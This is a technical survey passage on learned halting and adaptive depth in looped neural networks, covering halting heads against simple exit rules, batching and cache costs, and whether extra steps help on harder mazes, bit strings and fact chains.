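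### Tests on Ouro

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of stopping Ouro on MMLU: a fixed number of steps, the distance between successive hidden states, the halting head after the first training stage, and the head after both stages. The fully trained head had the highest accuracy at every average number of steps. At an average of 2.5 steps, it scored 66%, about two points more than the head from the first stage. At averages of two to three steps, the distance rule scored within one or two points of the fully trained head.

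These scores suggest that the first stage contributed little, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that even this stage produces a useful head. Running a random half of the questions for two steps and the rest for three would give about 63.6% at an average of 2.5 steps, based on Ouro 1.4B's scores with two and three fixed steps. The first-stage head's 64% is barely higher, so nearly all the benefit came from the second stage.

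Popescu and colleagues evaluated both sizes of the released Ouro models on six multiple-choice tests. For each of the 12 pairs of model and test, they used validation questions to choose the halting head's threshold and the best simple rule. The simple rule was more accurate on five pairs and the halting head on six, with one tie.

| Model | Test | Head: accuracy (%) | Head: average steps | Simple rule: accuracy (%) | Simple rule: average steps |
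|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | MMLU | 67.6 | 3.75 | 67.3 | 3.86 |
| 1.4B | HellaSwag | 72.8 | 3.94 | 72.9 | 3.13 |
| 1.4B | Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 59.8 | 2.65 | 59.5 | 3.12 |
| 2.6B | MMLU | 74.4 | 3.33 | 74.7 | 3.30 |
| 2.6B | HellaSwag | 77.5 | 2.93 | 77.6 | 3.69 |
| 2.6B | Elementary science facts (OpenBookQA) | 43.4 | 3.78 | 41.6 | 2.63 |

The simple rule was more accurate and stopped sooner on three pairs, while the head did better on both measures on two. Most accuracy gaps were 0.3 points or less and came from single runs. The simple rules also had an advantage because the researchers could choose among several for each test, and the best one varied between tests. On versions of Ouro trained to write out their reasoning, a simple rule gave the best result in 7 of 12 cases.

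In both studies, the trained head is slightly better on MMLU with the smaller model, but neither method is clearly better across all the tests. A user who already has Ouro's head has little reason to replace it, but these results are weak grounds for training one.

Learned halting has done better elsewhere. *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis, 2026) repeats only the attention calculation inside each layer, until each token's state changes by less than a set tolerance. Replacing the tolerance with an ACT-style halting head gave higher accuracy for the same amount of arithmetic on the GLUE language-understanding tests, and also reduced the median number of repetitions from five to four. Unlike looped language models, these models classify text rather than generate it.

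### The halting head also shapes the steps

Popescu and colleagues argue that a halting head can be good at choosing when to stop and still give poor results. In joint training, its halting distribution also weights the loss at each step, so it affects how much each step learns from each input. If the head puts most of its probability on step 5 for a hard problem, the earlier steps get little training on that problem and may never learn to solve it.

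To separate the two effects, they trained small looped models on arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per problem and a cap of six steps. Some models had a halting head and a loss like PonderNet's. Others had no head, and the weights of the six losses were the same for every problem:

loss = π(1)*L*(1) + … + π(6)*L*(6)

The weights were either all equal or geometric. The best geometric weights were 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17, with the remainder assigned to the last step. After training, the models without a head stopped once the gap between their two highest output scores was large enough. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy, over three training runs.

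| Loss weights | Exit rule | Steps for 95% | Steps for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | Score gap | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Fixed, geometric | Score gap | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Fixed, geometric | Same steps for every problem | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| From a one-layer head, uniform prior | Head | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| From a one-layer head, geometric prior | Head | 2.80 | Not reached |
| From a two-layer head, uniform prior | Head | 4.30 | Not reached |
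| From a two-layer head, geometric prior | Head | 3.58 | Not reached |

With fixed geometric weights and the score-gap rule, the model reached 95% accuracy in half as many steps as the best model with a halting head, which needed 2.80. Even without adapting the number of steps to each problem, it needed 2.50. Much of the advantage therefore came from the training rather than the exit rule.

The heads learned to assign later stops to problems with more operations. But when the researchers forced every problem to stop at a given step, the jointly trained models often did worse at the early steps, especially on hard problems. One of them, with a geometric prior and the strongest pull towards it, solved only 76% of the problems after all six steps. A model with fixed weights solved essentially all of them, and no exit rule can make up for that difference.

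Popescu and colleagues also froze the trained models and fitted new halting heads to their hidden states, so the heads could no longer affect what the steps learned. On the models with fixed weights, the new heads nearly matched the final step's accuracy in far fewer steps, though the simple rules did about as well. On the jointly trained models, the new heads did no better than the original ones, which is good evidence that the original heads did poorly because of those models' hidden states.

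The effect was smaller on parity, where every model was correct on at least 98.7% of lists of up to 40 bits. Models with fixed weights took 1.2 to 1.3 steps on average, while those with a halting head took 1.4 to 2.4. Fixed weights also need tuning. On the arithmetic task, putting half or more of the weight on the first step made later steps worse and lowered the model's best accuracy.

Ouro's second stage resembles the frozen-model experiment because it trains the head without changing the steps. On the arithmetic models, labels like Ouro's made the new heads stop later and gave worse results than PonderNet's loss. On MMLU, however, they improved Ouro's head by two to three points, so the best way to train a head on a frozen model may depend on the task. It is also not known whether fixed loss weights would improve Ouro itself, because testing that would require pretraining it again.

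## From predicted steps to saved time: exit rules, batches and caches

The comparisons of halting heads with simple rules mostly counted the average number of steps per token. The hardware may run many more steps than that average, and skipping a step does not always save time. Wu and colleagues measured these gaps in October 2026. They trained looped language models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a cap of eight steps. Their baseline is a model of the same size with no halting head, trained with sampled depths and tested with the same number of steps for every token.

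The quality measure is bits per byte. It is the sum of −log₂ of the probability the model gave each correct token in a test text, divided by the number of bytes in the text. A letter of plain English takes one byte, so a four-letter token with a probability of 1/16 adds 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Lower is better, and going from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters lowered the score by 0.24.

### Predicted and realised steps

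In the PonderNet example, the stopping probabilities at the four steps were 0.3, 0.35, 0.14 and 0.21, and the expected number of steps was 2.26. With a Q-exit threshold of 90%, the token would still run all four steps, because the first three probabilities add up to only 0.79. Under this rule, any token with more than 10% of its probability on the last step runs all the steps allowed, even if its expected number of steps is low.

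Most tokens did this in Wu and colleagues' first set of models, which had learned to predict from a weighted average of the states after all eight steps. At 370 million parameters, the head predicted an average of 3.7 steps, but tokens ran for an average of 7.8. Results were nearly the same at the other sizes. A head that matched the prior exactly would have stopped every token at step 6, so the prior does not explain the longer runs.

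Lowering the threshold makes tokens stop sooner, but the predictions get worse quickly. These are the results for the 370-million-parameter model:

| Threshold | Realised steps | Bits per byte | Baseline with the same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.8 | 1.081 | 1.088 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 1.097 | 1.089 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 1.138 | 1.090 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.276 | 1.108 |

The baseline does better than the halting model below about 7.3 steps, so the halting head can save less than one step out of eight. Stopping at random, as PonderNet does, reduces the number of steps actually run to the predicted average, but the model is then about 0.2 bits per byte worse than the baseline with the same number of steps.

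### No single state was ever scored

The cause is the training loss, which scores only one prediction per token, made from the average of all eight states. A token that stops early has produced only some of those states. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues let the models run all eight steps but made them predict from the last state alone. The 370-million-parameter model's score worsened from 1.081 to 1.256. Models trained with PonderNet's loss, which scores the prediction after every step, did not get worse.

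Scoring every step was still not enough when the prior was weak (β = 0.01): tokens ran more than six steps even with a threshold as low as 5%. The reason is the one Popescu and colleagues gave: the head's probabilities also weight the losses, so steps with low probability get little training. In one run, the expected number of steps rose from about 3.0 to 5.6 during training, although the prior's average was 3.1.

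A prior ten times as strong keeps enough weight on the early steps to train them. When every token had to stop after one step, the stronger prior improved the 370-million-parameter model from 1.430 to 1.158, compared with 1.221 for the baseline. The stronger prior made no difference to the model trained on averaged states, which stayed at about 1.61. With β at 1, the prior was too strong, and the head stopped nearly every token at the same step.

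### How good is the better head?

With the stronger prior and a threshold of 30%, the 370-million-parameter model ran an average of 2.8 steps per token and beat the baseline at that number of steps by 0.022 bits per byte.

Only part of such a lead comes from giving the right tokens more steps. In the 140-million-parameter model, Wu and colleagues assigned the head's step counts to random tokens instead. This cut the lead of about 0.020 by 0.008. Much of the rest came from a weakness in the baseline, whose training averaged eight steps and used three or fewer for only about 4% of the text. When they retrained the baseline with an average of four steps, the lead fell to 0.006. The halting model also did no better than a model trained to run three steps every time.

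The head could also have allocated steps better. It gave the most steps to the tokens with the highest loss, but tokens of middling difficulty gained about three times as much from extra steps. Many of the hardest tokens are probably unpredictable, like the ID numbers in Graves's Wikipedia experiment.

### A batch waits for its slowest token

Servers usually generate text for many users at once, because the chip can then fetch each parameter once and use it for every sequence. Suppose four sequences each produce a token, and the tokens stop after 1, 2, 2 and 4 steps. The average is 2.25 steps, but the batch runs for four, until the last token stops. Larger batches are more likely to include a slow token. If 5% of tokens need all eight steps, and tokens stop independently, a batch of 32 contains at least one of them 81% of the time, since 1 − 0.95³² = 0.81.

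Wu and colleagues generated 32 sequences together and counted the steps each batch ran. The last two columns give the halting model's lead over the baseline, in bits per byte, when the baseline ran either as many steps as the average token used or as many as the batch ran.

| Parameters | Predicted steps | Realised steps | Steps the batch ran | Lead at realised steps | Lead at the batch's steps |
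|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| 370 million | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 770 million | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 0.025 | 0.003 |

The lead disappears because the baseline could run 4.4 steps for every token in roughly the same time, and its predictions are much better after 4.4 steps than after 2.8. The lead at 770 million parameters is small but consistent across training runs. The researchers estimate that it equals about 9% more throughput at the same quality. They did not train this kind of model at 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the lead keeps growing.

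The speedup is even smaller when processing a prompt, because all its tokens go through the model in one pass. In a 2,048-token prompt, the average token stopped after 2.9 steps, but at least one ran six. The pass was only 1.18 times as fast as running all eight steps. It would have been 1.96 times as fast if every token had stopped at the average.

Removing stopped tokens from the batch before each step slowed generation to 0.84 to 0.87 times the speed of letting the whole batch continue. A step over 32 tokens takes about as long as a step over ten, because most of the time is spent fetching parameters, and regrouping the tokens adds work.

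Ouro has the same problem even though its halting head chooses well. Wu and colleagues tested the 2.6-billion-parameter version with a threshold of 5%, at which tokens ran an average of 2.4 of the four steps. Letting the head choose which tokens to continue gave a 0.30 bits per byte improvement over assigning the same average number of steps without regard to the token. But a batch of 32 tokens ran 3.6 steps on average, and the improvement over running Ouro for that many steps was at most 0.012 bits per byte. At a threshold of 50%, where Ouro kept its full quality, tokens skipped about a tenth of the steps, but the batch skipped only about 1%.

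### Estimating the gain before training a head

Even a batch that stops early saves less time than its step count suggests, because the layers outside the loop always run. If *f* is the share of a full pass spent in the repeated block and *T* is the cap, then running *t* steps takes this fraction of the full time:

cost = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *t*/*T*

The 370-million-parameter model has four entry layers, four repeated layers and four exit layers, and its measured *f* is 0.79. A batch that runs 4.4 of eight steps therefore costs

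0.21 + 0.79 × 4.4/8 = 0.64

of a full pass, a speedup of about 1.55. The measured speedup was about 1.6, compared with about 2.3 for stopping every token at the average. Even a single step would be only about 3.2 times as fast as eight. Ouro repeats its whole stack, so *f* is close to 1 and skipping steps saves proportionately more.

Wu and colleagues propose a test, run before training a halting head, that puts an upper limit on what the head could gain. The test assumes that stopping a token early cannot give better predictions than running it to the cap. The 370-million-parameter baseline scored 1.108 bits per byte after three steps and 1.088 after eight, a difference of 0.020. Models trained to always run eight steps were up to 0.007 better than the baseline at eight. A head that averages three steps can therefore beat the baseline's three-step score by at most about 0.03 bits per byte.

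For batches of 32, the test requires an estimate of how many steps a batch will run. At the measured ratio of 1.55, an average of three steps becomes 4.65. The baseline is only about 0.005 worse at 4.65 steps than at eight, which lowers the limit to about 0.01.

The test is easy to run and its assumption is reasonable, but the low limit applies to models that gain little from their later steps. Ouro's score improves more than 15 times as much over the range where its head stops tokens, so a head could help far more. That benefit shrinks under batching if most of the improvement comes before the step at which a typical batch finishes, because the baseline then gets it too.

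### What a stopped token leaves in the cache

When a model generates one sequence at a time, no token has to wait for another to finish. But stopping early leaves gaps in the cache, because looped models normally store separate keys and values for each step. If "river" stops after step 2 and a later token, "bridge", runs four steps, "bridge" has no keys and values from "river" to attend to at steps 3 and 4. The batches of 32 avoided this problem because stopped tokens kept running with the others, so their keys and values were still stored at every step.

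The simplest policy is to hide the stopped token at the steps it skipped. With this policy, the 370-million-parameter model went from 0.022 ahead of the baseline to 0.035 behind it, even after a 512-token prompt with complete entries. The model had always seen complete entries in training, which probably explains much of the decline.

Reusing the token's last computed keys and values at every later step worked much better. It preserved a lead of 0.020 and added almost no time. In actual generation, the model ran about as fast as the baseline with three steps and was 0.013 bits per byte better.

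A third option is to freeze the token's hidden state and compute the missing keys and values from it at each later layer. At 370 and 770 million parameters, this was even worse than hiding the token, and it broke the smaller Ouro model. In training, each layer receives the previous layer's output, not a repeated frozen state. Some early-exit systems instead run the skipped layers in a later pass, which gives exact keys and values but makes the model do the computation it had skipped.

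With weight sharing, the reused entries at least come from the same layer, one or more steps earlier. In CALM, whose layers have separate parameters, copying keys and values into skipped layers hurt performance, while copying the hidden state did not. But Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why reuse works. The keys that a stopped token would have computed differed from the reused ones by 13% to 18%, and the values by 20% to 26%. Reuse also worked in models where the difference was much larger.

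### Sharing one set of entries

Reuse can also save memory. With a separate set for each of its four steps, Ouro 1.4B needs 3 gigabytes of cache for a text of 4,096 tokens. Zhu and colleagues tried keeping a single set while the model generated its answers:

| Entries kept | School maths (GSM8K, %) | Competition maths (MATH500, %) |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Last step only | 78.9 | 80.4 |
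| Average of the four steps | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| First step only | 18.7 | 8.4 |

The last step's entries, but not the first step's, can evidently replace the others. Sharing entries while the model processed the prompt lowered the GSM8K score by more than 10 points.

*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* reports a far worse result. When each step overwrote the previous step's entries, in the prompt as well as the answer, Ouro's GSM8K score fell from 78.1% to 0.2%. The two studies treated the prompt differently, which may explain part of the large gap between this result and the other study's drop of more than 10 points. Giving the first step its own entries and letting the other three share a set brought the score back to 72.4%. Huginn did slightly better with one shared set than with 16 separate ones, at 32.5% compared with 30.9%. Each model therefore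 has to be tested with shared entries, unless its training prepares it for them.

*CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of such training on a looped version of Mamba, a state-space model. Each layer of a state-space model keeps a running summary that every new token updates, instead of storing keys and values for each token. The looped version has a separate summary for each step, so a token that stops early never updates the summaries for later steps. Unlike missing keys and values, a skipped update can't be filled in later, because later tokens have already changed the summary. In a 370-million-parameter model with a halting head like Ouro's, skipping steps this way raised perplexity from about 12 to almost 600 at worst.

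Their remedy, also called CHASE, is to continue training while some tokens actually skip the deeper steps. Each of these tokens is scored at the step where it stops. Perplexity then stayed within 3% to 4% of its four-step value, even when the model ran only about half of the steps.

The benefit depended on model size. At 370 million parameters, CHASE had a perplexity of 12.3 with two steps on average, against 12.7 for a model that ran its layers once. At 140 million, it had a perplexity of 16.5 with 2.2 steps, worse than the 15.8 of a model that ran its layers once. Yu and colleagues also report that CHASE maintained accuracy on seven language tests, but all their models scored close to chance on most of these, so perplexity is the better measure.

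They measured speed on prompts only. Skipping steps gave no speedup for a single prompt, but it made processing 64 prompts together up to 1.8 times as fast. CHASE removes stopped tokens before each step, which saves more time in larger batches because the chip then spends most of its time on arithmetic. An average of 2.76 steps out of four should have made the model 1.45 times as fast, but with 16 prompts it was only 1.29 times as fast.

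### Refilling the freed places

Standard text-generation software treats a pass through the model as indivisible and the same for every token. This hindered Zhu and colleagues when they tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training favours the correct ones. Reinforcement learning requires fast generation, but the available software could not stop tokens at different steps.

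Zhu and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. In the first, the software generated every token with all four steps, but the training loss used the step at which the halting head would have stopped. Training therefore adjusted the prediction from a different step than the one that produced the token, and performance did not improve. In the second, the model always used four steps. Training ran normally, but the model still did no better than before, so variable depth cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect that such small models had little left to gain after extensive fine-tuning.

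Continuous depth batching removes the software obstacle by forming a new batch after every step. Tokens at different steps can share a batch because every step uses the same parameters. When a token stops, the exit layers produce the next token of its sequence, which takes its place in the batch and starts at step 1. *Mixture-of-Recursions* had already reported speedups from a similar scheme, but without counting the time for prompts, scheduling or cache updates. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (August 2026) counts all three.

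In one recorded run with 64 sequences on Ouro 1.4B, 29 tokens stopped after the same step. The next step ran with 34 tokens without refilling, while refilling added 29 new tokens and kept the batch at 64. For short texts, the study's measurements imply that a step takes about 5.4 milliseconds to fetch the parameters, plus about 0.04 milliseconds per token. Shrinking the batch from 64 to 34 removes almost half the arithmetic but only about 15% of the time. Refilling processes 30 more tokens in the same step for little extra time.

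The software also can't prepare the next batch until the halting head has determined which tokens will stop, and the chip sits idle during the wait. A replacement head trained to make this decision one step earlier was about as accurate as the original on GSM8K, but it cannot stop a token before step 2.

They measured throughput on a single H100 GPU, using short instructions, chat messages and long scientific articles. With refilling, Ouro generated 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as it did when running all four steps. This was 96% to 99% of the speedup they estimated was possible with those exits. Huginn reached 1.30 to 1.37 times its full-depth throughput, but did best without refilling. Half of its distinct layers are outside the loop, and refilling means running those layers often, on only a few tokens at a time.

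These are measured running times, so they are stronger evidence than counts of skipped steps. But the tests replayed exits recorded in advance and did not check the quality of the text. They also used one shared set of cache entries, the layout with which Ouro solved almost no maths problems. The comparison is fair because the full-depth runs used the same layout, but a working version of Ouro would need more memory or further training. In separate tests on GSM8K, Ouro performed well with averages as low as about 2.5 steps, and deciding when to stop for each token gave higher accuracy than a fixed number of steps at the same average.

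Wu and colleagues did not test refilling. If it brought the computation for a batch close to the average number of steps, their 370-million-parameter model's lead over the baseline would be closer to 0.022 than to 0.001. Refilling may suit their models less well than Ouro, since eight of the 370-million-parameter model's twelve distinct layers are outside the loop. Even with refilling, the halting model would be no better than one trained to run three steps every time, which needs neither a halting head nor special software.

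## Taking more steps on harder problems than those in training

A network that repeats a block can run for more steps than it did in training, so in principle it could learn from easy problems and solve hard ones by running longer. PonderNet's parity networks did this on lists up to twice as long as those in training. The Universal Transformer made mistakes copying much longer strings and barely learned to add them, and Ouro got worse after its fourth step. Later experiments suggest that extra steps help when the task has a procedure the network can repeat, the hidden state stays usable throughout, and the stopping rule still works on inputs harder than any in training.

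### Longer strings and larger mazes

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained convolutional networks that repeat a block of four layers. Training used a fixed number of steps, and the researchers then allowed more steps on harder problems. They used three tasks:

- **Prefix sums:** for each bit in a string, the network outputs the parity of all the bits up to that point. It trained on 32 bits and was tested on 40 and 44.
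- **Mazes:** the network marks the path from start to finish in a picture. It trained on 9 × 9 mazes and was tested on 13 × 13.
- **Chess puzzles:** the network picks the best move. It trained on puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385 and was tested on harder ones.

With the same number of layers, the repeated networks did only somewhat better than ordinary ones, solving 31% of the 40-bit strings at 44 layers compared with 25%. With extra steps, they solved over 90% of the longer strings. Ordinary networks with up to 528 layers never got above 53% on 40 bits, so depth alone does not explain the result. Networks trained with 20 steps on mazes solved about half of the larger mazes, and five more steps raised this to over 70%. The gains on chess were modest.

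The outputs after each step also looked as if the network was following a procedure. On prefix sums, it settled the first bits first and moved along the string. But after solving some mazes, the network got a few pixels wrong when it ran for more steps. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore took each answer from the step where the network's confidence was highest.

### Why answers decayed

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this decay overthinking and suspected two causes. The original networks received the problem only once, so small errors in the state could gradually corrupt their only copy of it. Training with a fixed number of steps could also teach a network behavior specific to certain steps, such as step 5, that would not help at step 500.

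Their first remedy was to supply the input again at every step, which Huginn later did too. The second, progressive training, starts from a partly finished solution. The network runs a random number of steps *n* without storing gradients, then *k* more steps with them. The loss combines the result with that of an ordinary run of *m* steps:

loss = (1 − α) × *L*(*m*) + α × *L*(*n* + *k*)

In the main experiments, *m* was 30, and *n* + *k* was at most *m*. Because the starting point varies, the network has to improve whatever state it receives, and it gets less information about how many steps it has already taken.

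With both changes, networks trained on 32 bits solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 steps, while the original design solved none. The networks needed the extra steps because each convolution passes information only to neighbouring positions. At five layers per step, a signal from the first bit takes about 100 steps to reach the last one.

Re-injecting the input alone gave the same accuracy on strings but took about twice as many steps. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks without re-injection failed, those with re-injection alone solved 83%, and those with both changes solved 97%. The best networks also solved 74% of 201 × 201 mazes, and one solved an 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 steps. On chess, the two changes improved accuracy by only about 4%, but they prevented the decline that other repeated networks showed after about 70 steps.

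Re-injection lets a network recover after its state is replaced. In one experiment, researchers let a network work on a maze for 50 steps, then swapped in the state from a different maze. With re-injection, the network returned to the first maze and solved it. A network without re-injection can only continue with the second maze, because the swapped state is all it has to work from. Networks with re-injection recovered even when the researchers set the whole state to zero.

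Since the answers no longer decayed, these networks did not need a halting head. A user could allow a generous number of steps, although some would be wasted on easy problems. In a preliminary test, a loss that weighted later steps more heavily, to penalize running time, reduced accuracy on 512-bit strings to 72%. The maze network trained with this loss solved 94% of 33 × 33 mazes but no 59 × 59 mazes. *DART* (2026), a more recent training method for the same kind of generalization, also has no learned halting policy.

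### What the maze network learned

Mazes can be harder in ways other than size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested Bansal and colleagues' network on mazes that differed from the training set in other ways. With 3,000 steps, it solved every test maze up to 99 × 99 that, like the training mazes, had no loops and started at a dead end.

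When the start of the maze could have several open neighbours, accuracy fell from 100% to 72%, even on 9 × 9 mazes. Adding loops to the mazes also reduced accuracy sharply. Taking more steps did not help in either case.

The failures on loops suggest that the network had learned a simple method called dead-end filling. This method blocks off every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the finish, and repeats this until no such squares remain. Each round shortens the dead ends, so larger mazes tend to need more rounds. In a maze without loops, only the correct path is left, but a loop has no dead end, so it stays in the answer. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

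The match is only partial because dead-end filling, unlike the network, has no trouble with a start that has several neighbours. Still, it is good evidence that the network learned a repeatable procedure, though it works only on a certain kind of maze. Including some mazes with loops in training greatly improved accuracy on such mazes, but made the networks worse at scaling up to larger ones.

### Looped transformers on longer chains

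In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), Fan, Du and colleagues applied the idea to transformers on tasks such as parity and binary addition. Their model also receives the input at every step. In training, the number of steps depends on the length of the input, so an addition problem with 12-digit numbers gets 12 steps. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues object that this assumes someone knows how much work each problem needs, which is seldom true outside such tasks.

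Kohli and colleagues studied questions that chain facts stored in the model's parameters. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model must first retrieve John Lennon and then his spouse. An ordinary transformer may retrieve Lennon in its middle layers but store the fact about his spouse only in earlier layers, which have already run. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can retrieve the second fact on a later pass.

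In tests on made-up facts, ordinary transformers never learned to combine two facts that had appeared only separately in training. Looped transformers did, but only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, whereas memorizing the training set took about 100. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that such combinations remain imperfect because the second step receives a noisy version of the intermediate answer. Making that version more like the model's usual vector for the same token closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations without further training.

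Kohli and colleagues then trained models on chains of up to 12 facts and tested them on longer ones. The models did poorly on longer chains when they ran for no more steps than in training. Given more steps, a model trained with six steps handled chains of up to 14 facts, and one trained with eight handled up to 19. A model trained with a random number of steps, from two to eight, also handled up to 19. Training with a random number of steps worked better than training with any fixed number when they kept adding longer chains to the training data for as long as a model could learn them.

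These models also overthink. As they run, the correct answer's lead in score over its closest competitor grows, peaks, and then shrinks. The lead shrank more slowly in models trained with random numbers of steps. Re-injecting the input did not solve the problem, although it did in the maze networks.

### How a state stops being usable

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained models of both designs to follow chains of up to 11 relations given in the prompt, and examined their internal computations. In Fan and colleagues' design, the position where the answer will appear stores the current result, and each step applies the next relation to it. In Kohli and colleagues' design, the result moves along the sequence from one relation to the next. Both procedures continued past 11 relations, then became unreliable.

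In the second design, a result can remain readable after the model can no longer build on it. Liang and colleagues copied an intermediate result into a later position and measured the probability the model then gave to the correct next result. It was 0.65 for a newly computed result but only 0.04 for one that had been through further steps, even though the older result was readable 97% of the time. Adding a fixed vector to the older state raised the probability to 0.70. A state can therefore contain the right information in a form the model cannot use in its next step, which may be why supplying the question again is not always enough.

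In the first design, long prompts damaged the stored result. On 30-token prompts, only 5.5% of the steps just beyond the training length gave the right next result. Replacing the stored state with the one from a 20-token version of the same problem raised that share to 84%.

The models rarely recovered from a mistake, so errors accumulate over a chain. If a model has a 2% chance of failing on each relation and never recovers, it gets 80% of 11-relation chains right but only 56% of 29-relation chains. If the failure rate also rises with chain length, as the damaged states suggest, accuracy falls faster.

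On some tasks, a model can score well on longer inputs without carrying out every step. One task was to multiply a running number by the next input and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by *M*. If *M* is 50 and an input is 10, the result depends only on the running number's remainder after division by 5. A few inputs like this erase most of what came before, so the last part of the sequence can be enough to determine the answer. Models of the first design handled longer inputs for every non-prime *M* tested, but for only one of the primes, 11. With *M* = 50, the correct intermediate results were hard to find in the model's states until near the end.

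### Learning how many steps to train with

Kuo and colleagues used Fan and colleagues' design to study how the number of steps used in training affects results on longer inputs. They trained models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. They tried fixed schedules, random schedules, and one set by a halting head trained with reinforcement learning.

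The halting head defines a distribution over steps 1 to 20, as in PonderNet. For each training problem, the software draws one step τ from this distribution and computes the loss only there. The looped block learns from that loss in the usual way. The head receives a reward *R*, equal to the loss with its sign reversed, and its parameters move in the direction

(*R* − *b*) × the gradient of ln *p*(τ)

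where *b* is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose the average loss has been 0.5, so *b* is −0.5, and the model draws step 12 and gets a loss of 0.2. Then *R* − *b* is 0.3, and the update makes step 12 more likely for similar problems. A small reward for entropy keeps the distribution spread out.

The table shows average accuracy on problems with 20 to 60 digits. The "best step" column counts a problem as solved if the answer was right after any of the first n + 2 steps, where n is the number of digits. This is the accuracy the model could reach with perfect stopping. The next column uses a stopping rule that does not require the correct answer.

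| Steps in training | Best step (%) | Stopping rule (%) | Variation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 7.4 |
| Number of digits | 22.1 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Number of digits, plus or minus up to 5 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 5.9 |
| Learned by reinforcement | 45.0 | 39.2 | 2.7 |
| PonderNet-style head | 29.4 | – | 15.1 |

The learned schedule was the most accurate and the most consistent, and the head assigned more steps to longer numbers. But average accuracy with the best step was at least 90% only up to 30 digits, about one and a half times the training length. The method does not save computation in training, because the model always runs all 20 steps to obtain the distribution.

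The PonderNet-style head often put nearly all its probability on one step, and its results depended heavily on the order of the training data. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the cause is a feedback loop like the one in Ouro's pretraining, where more probable steps get more training.

That loop probably isn't the whole explanation, because the reinforcement method has it too. Drawing a step with probability *p* and training on its loss has the same average effect on the block as weighting that loss by *p*. Without the entropy reward, the reinforcement-trained head also collapsed, and accuracy with the best step fell to 12.5%. Other differences include sampling noise and the entropy reward, which was ten times as strong for the PonderNet-style head. Kuo and colleagues note that the original PonderNet used a prior to keep its distribution spread out, but they don't say whether their version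 had one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against PonderNet itself.

Learned stopping also gave the best results on two of the other three tasks, checking nested brackets and listing the distinct symbols in a sequence. On copying, its results were consistent across training runs but worse, at 41% with its own stopping rule against 54% for the random schedule. A schedule can lead different training runs to the same procedure even if that procedure does not extend to longer inputs.

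### Whether the stopping rule carries over

A halting head trained on easy problems may halt too early on hard ones, as happened with the long paths in Chen's graph experiments.

*Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with ACT in image networks. One task was to judge whether two dots lie on the same one of several curves. The networks trained on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments, and on 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 mazes. The table shows their accuracy on harder problems. Guessing gives 50% on curves and 0% on mazes.

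| Network | Stopping rule | Curves of 21 segments (%) | Curves of 24 segments (%) | 19 × 19 mazes (%) | 25 × 25 mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN | ACT | 92.9 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 50.0 |
| ConvGRU | ACT | 82.6 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 46.9 |
| hConvGRU | State has settled | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 21.4 |
| hConvGRU | Same steps as in training | 64.2 | 58.4 | 16.2 | 5.3 |

The networks with ACT took more steps on longer curves and on mazes with longer solutions, so the halting head generalized to somewhat harder problems. On most of the hardest curves, however, LocRNN took only about nine steps, fewer than the 12 allowed in training. The curve results therefore show that the head could adjust the number of steps for unfamiliar inputs, but not that the network could run for many more steps than it did in training.

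Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that learned halting works better than waiting for the state to settle. But they tested the settling rule only on hConvGRU, a different design that trained successfully on curves in just one of three runs, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the halting rule from that of the network. On mazes, the settling rule greatly improved hConvGRU's results compared with running it for a fixed number of steps.

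Convergence tests can stop too early or too late on unfamiliar problems. A network solving a maze may mark no path for the first several steps, so its unchanging output looks like a settled answer. Kohli and colleagues found that Huginn's divergence rule also stopped too early on long chains, when the prediction had nearly stopped changing but was still uncertain. They got better results by also requiring the prediction's entropy to be low.

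In Knutson and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the state of Bansal and colleagues' network ended up alternating between two points on most mazes. A rule that halts the network once its state stops changing would never have halted it on those mazes, yet its answers were correct. A deep equilibrium network always settled to a fixed point but made more mistakes on large mazes.

### Small puzzle solvers

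Two small networks learned to solve hard puzzles from about 1,000 training examples per task. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM) (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 27 million parameters and two modules that run repeatedly, one updating several times for each update of the other. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced both modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has at most 7 million parameters.

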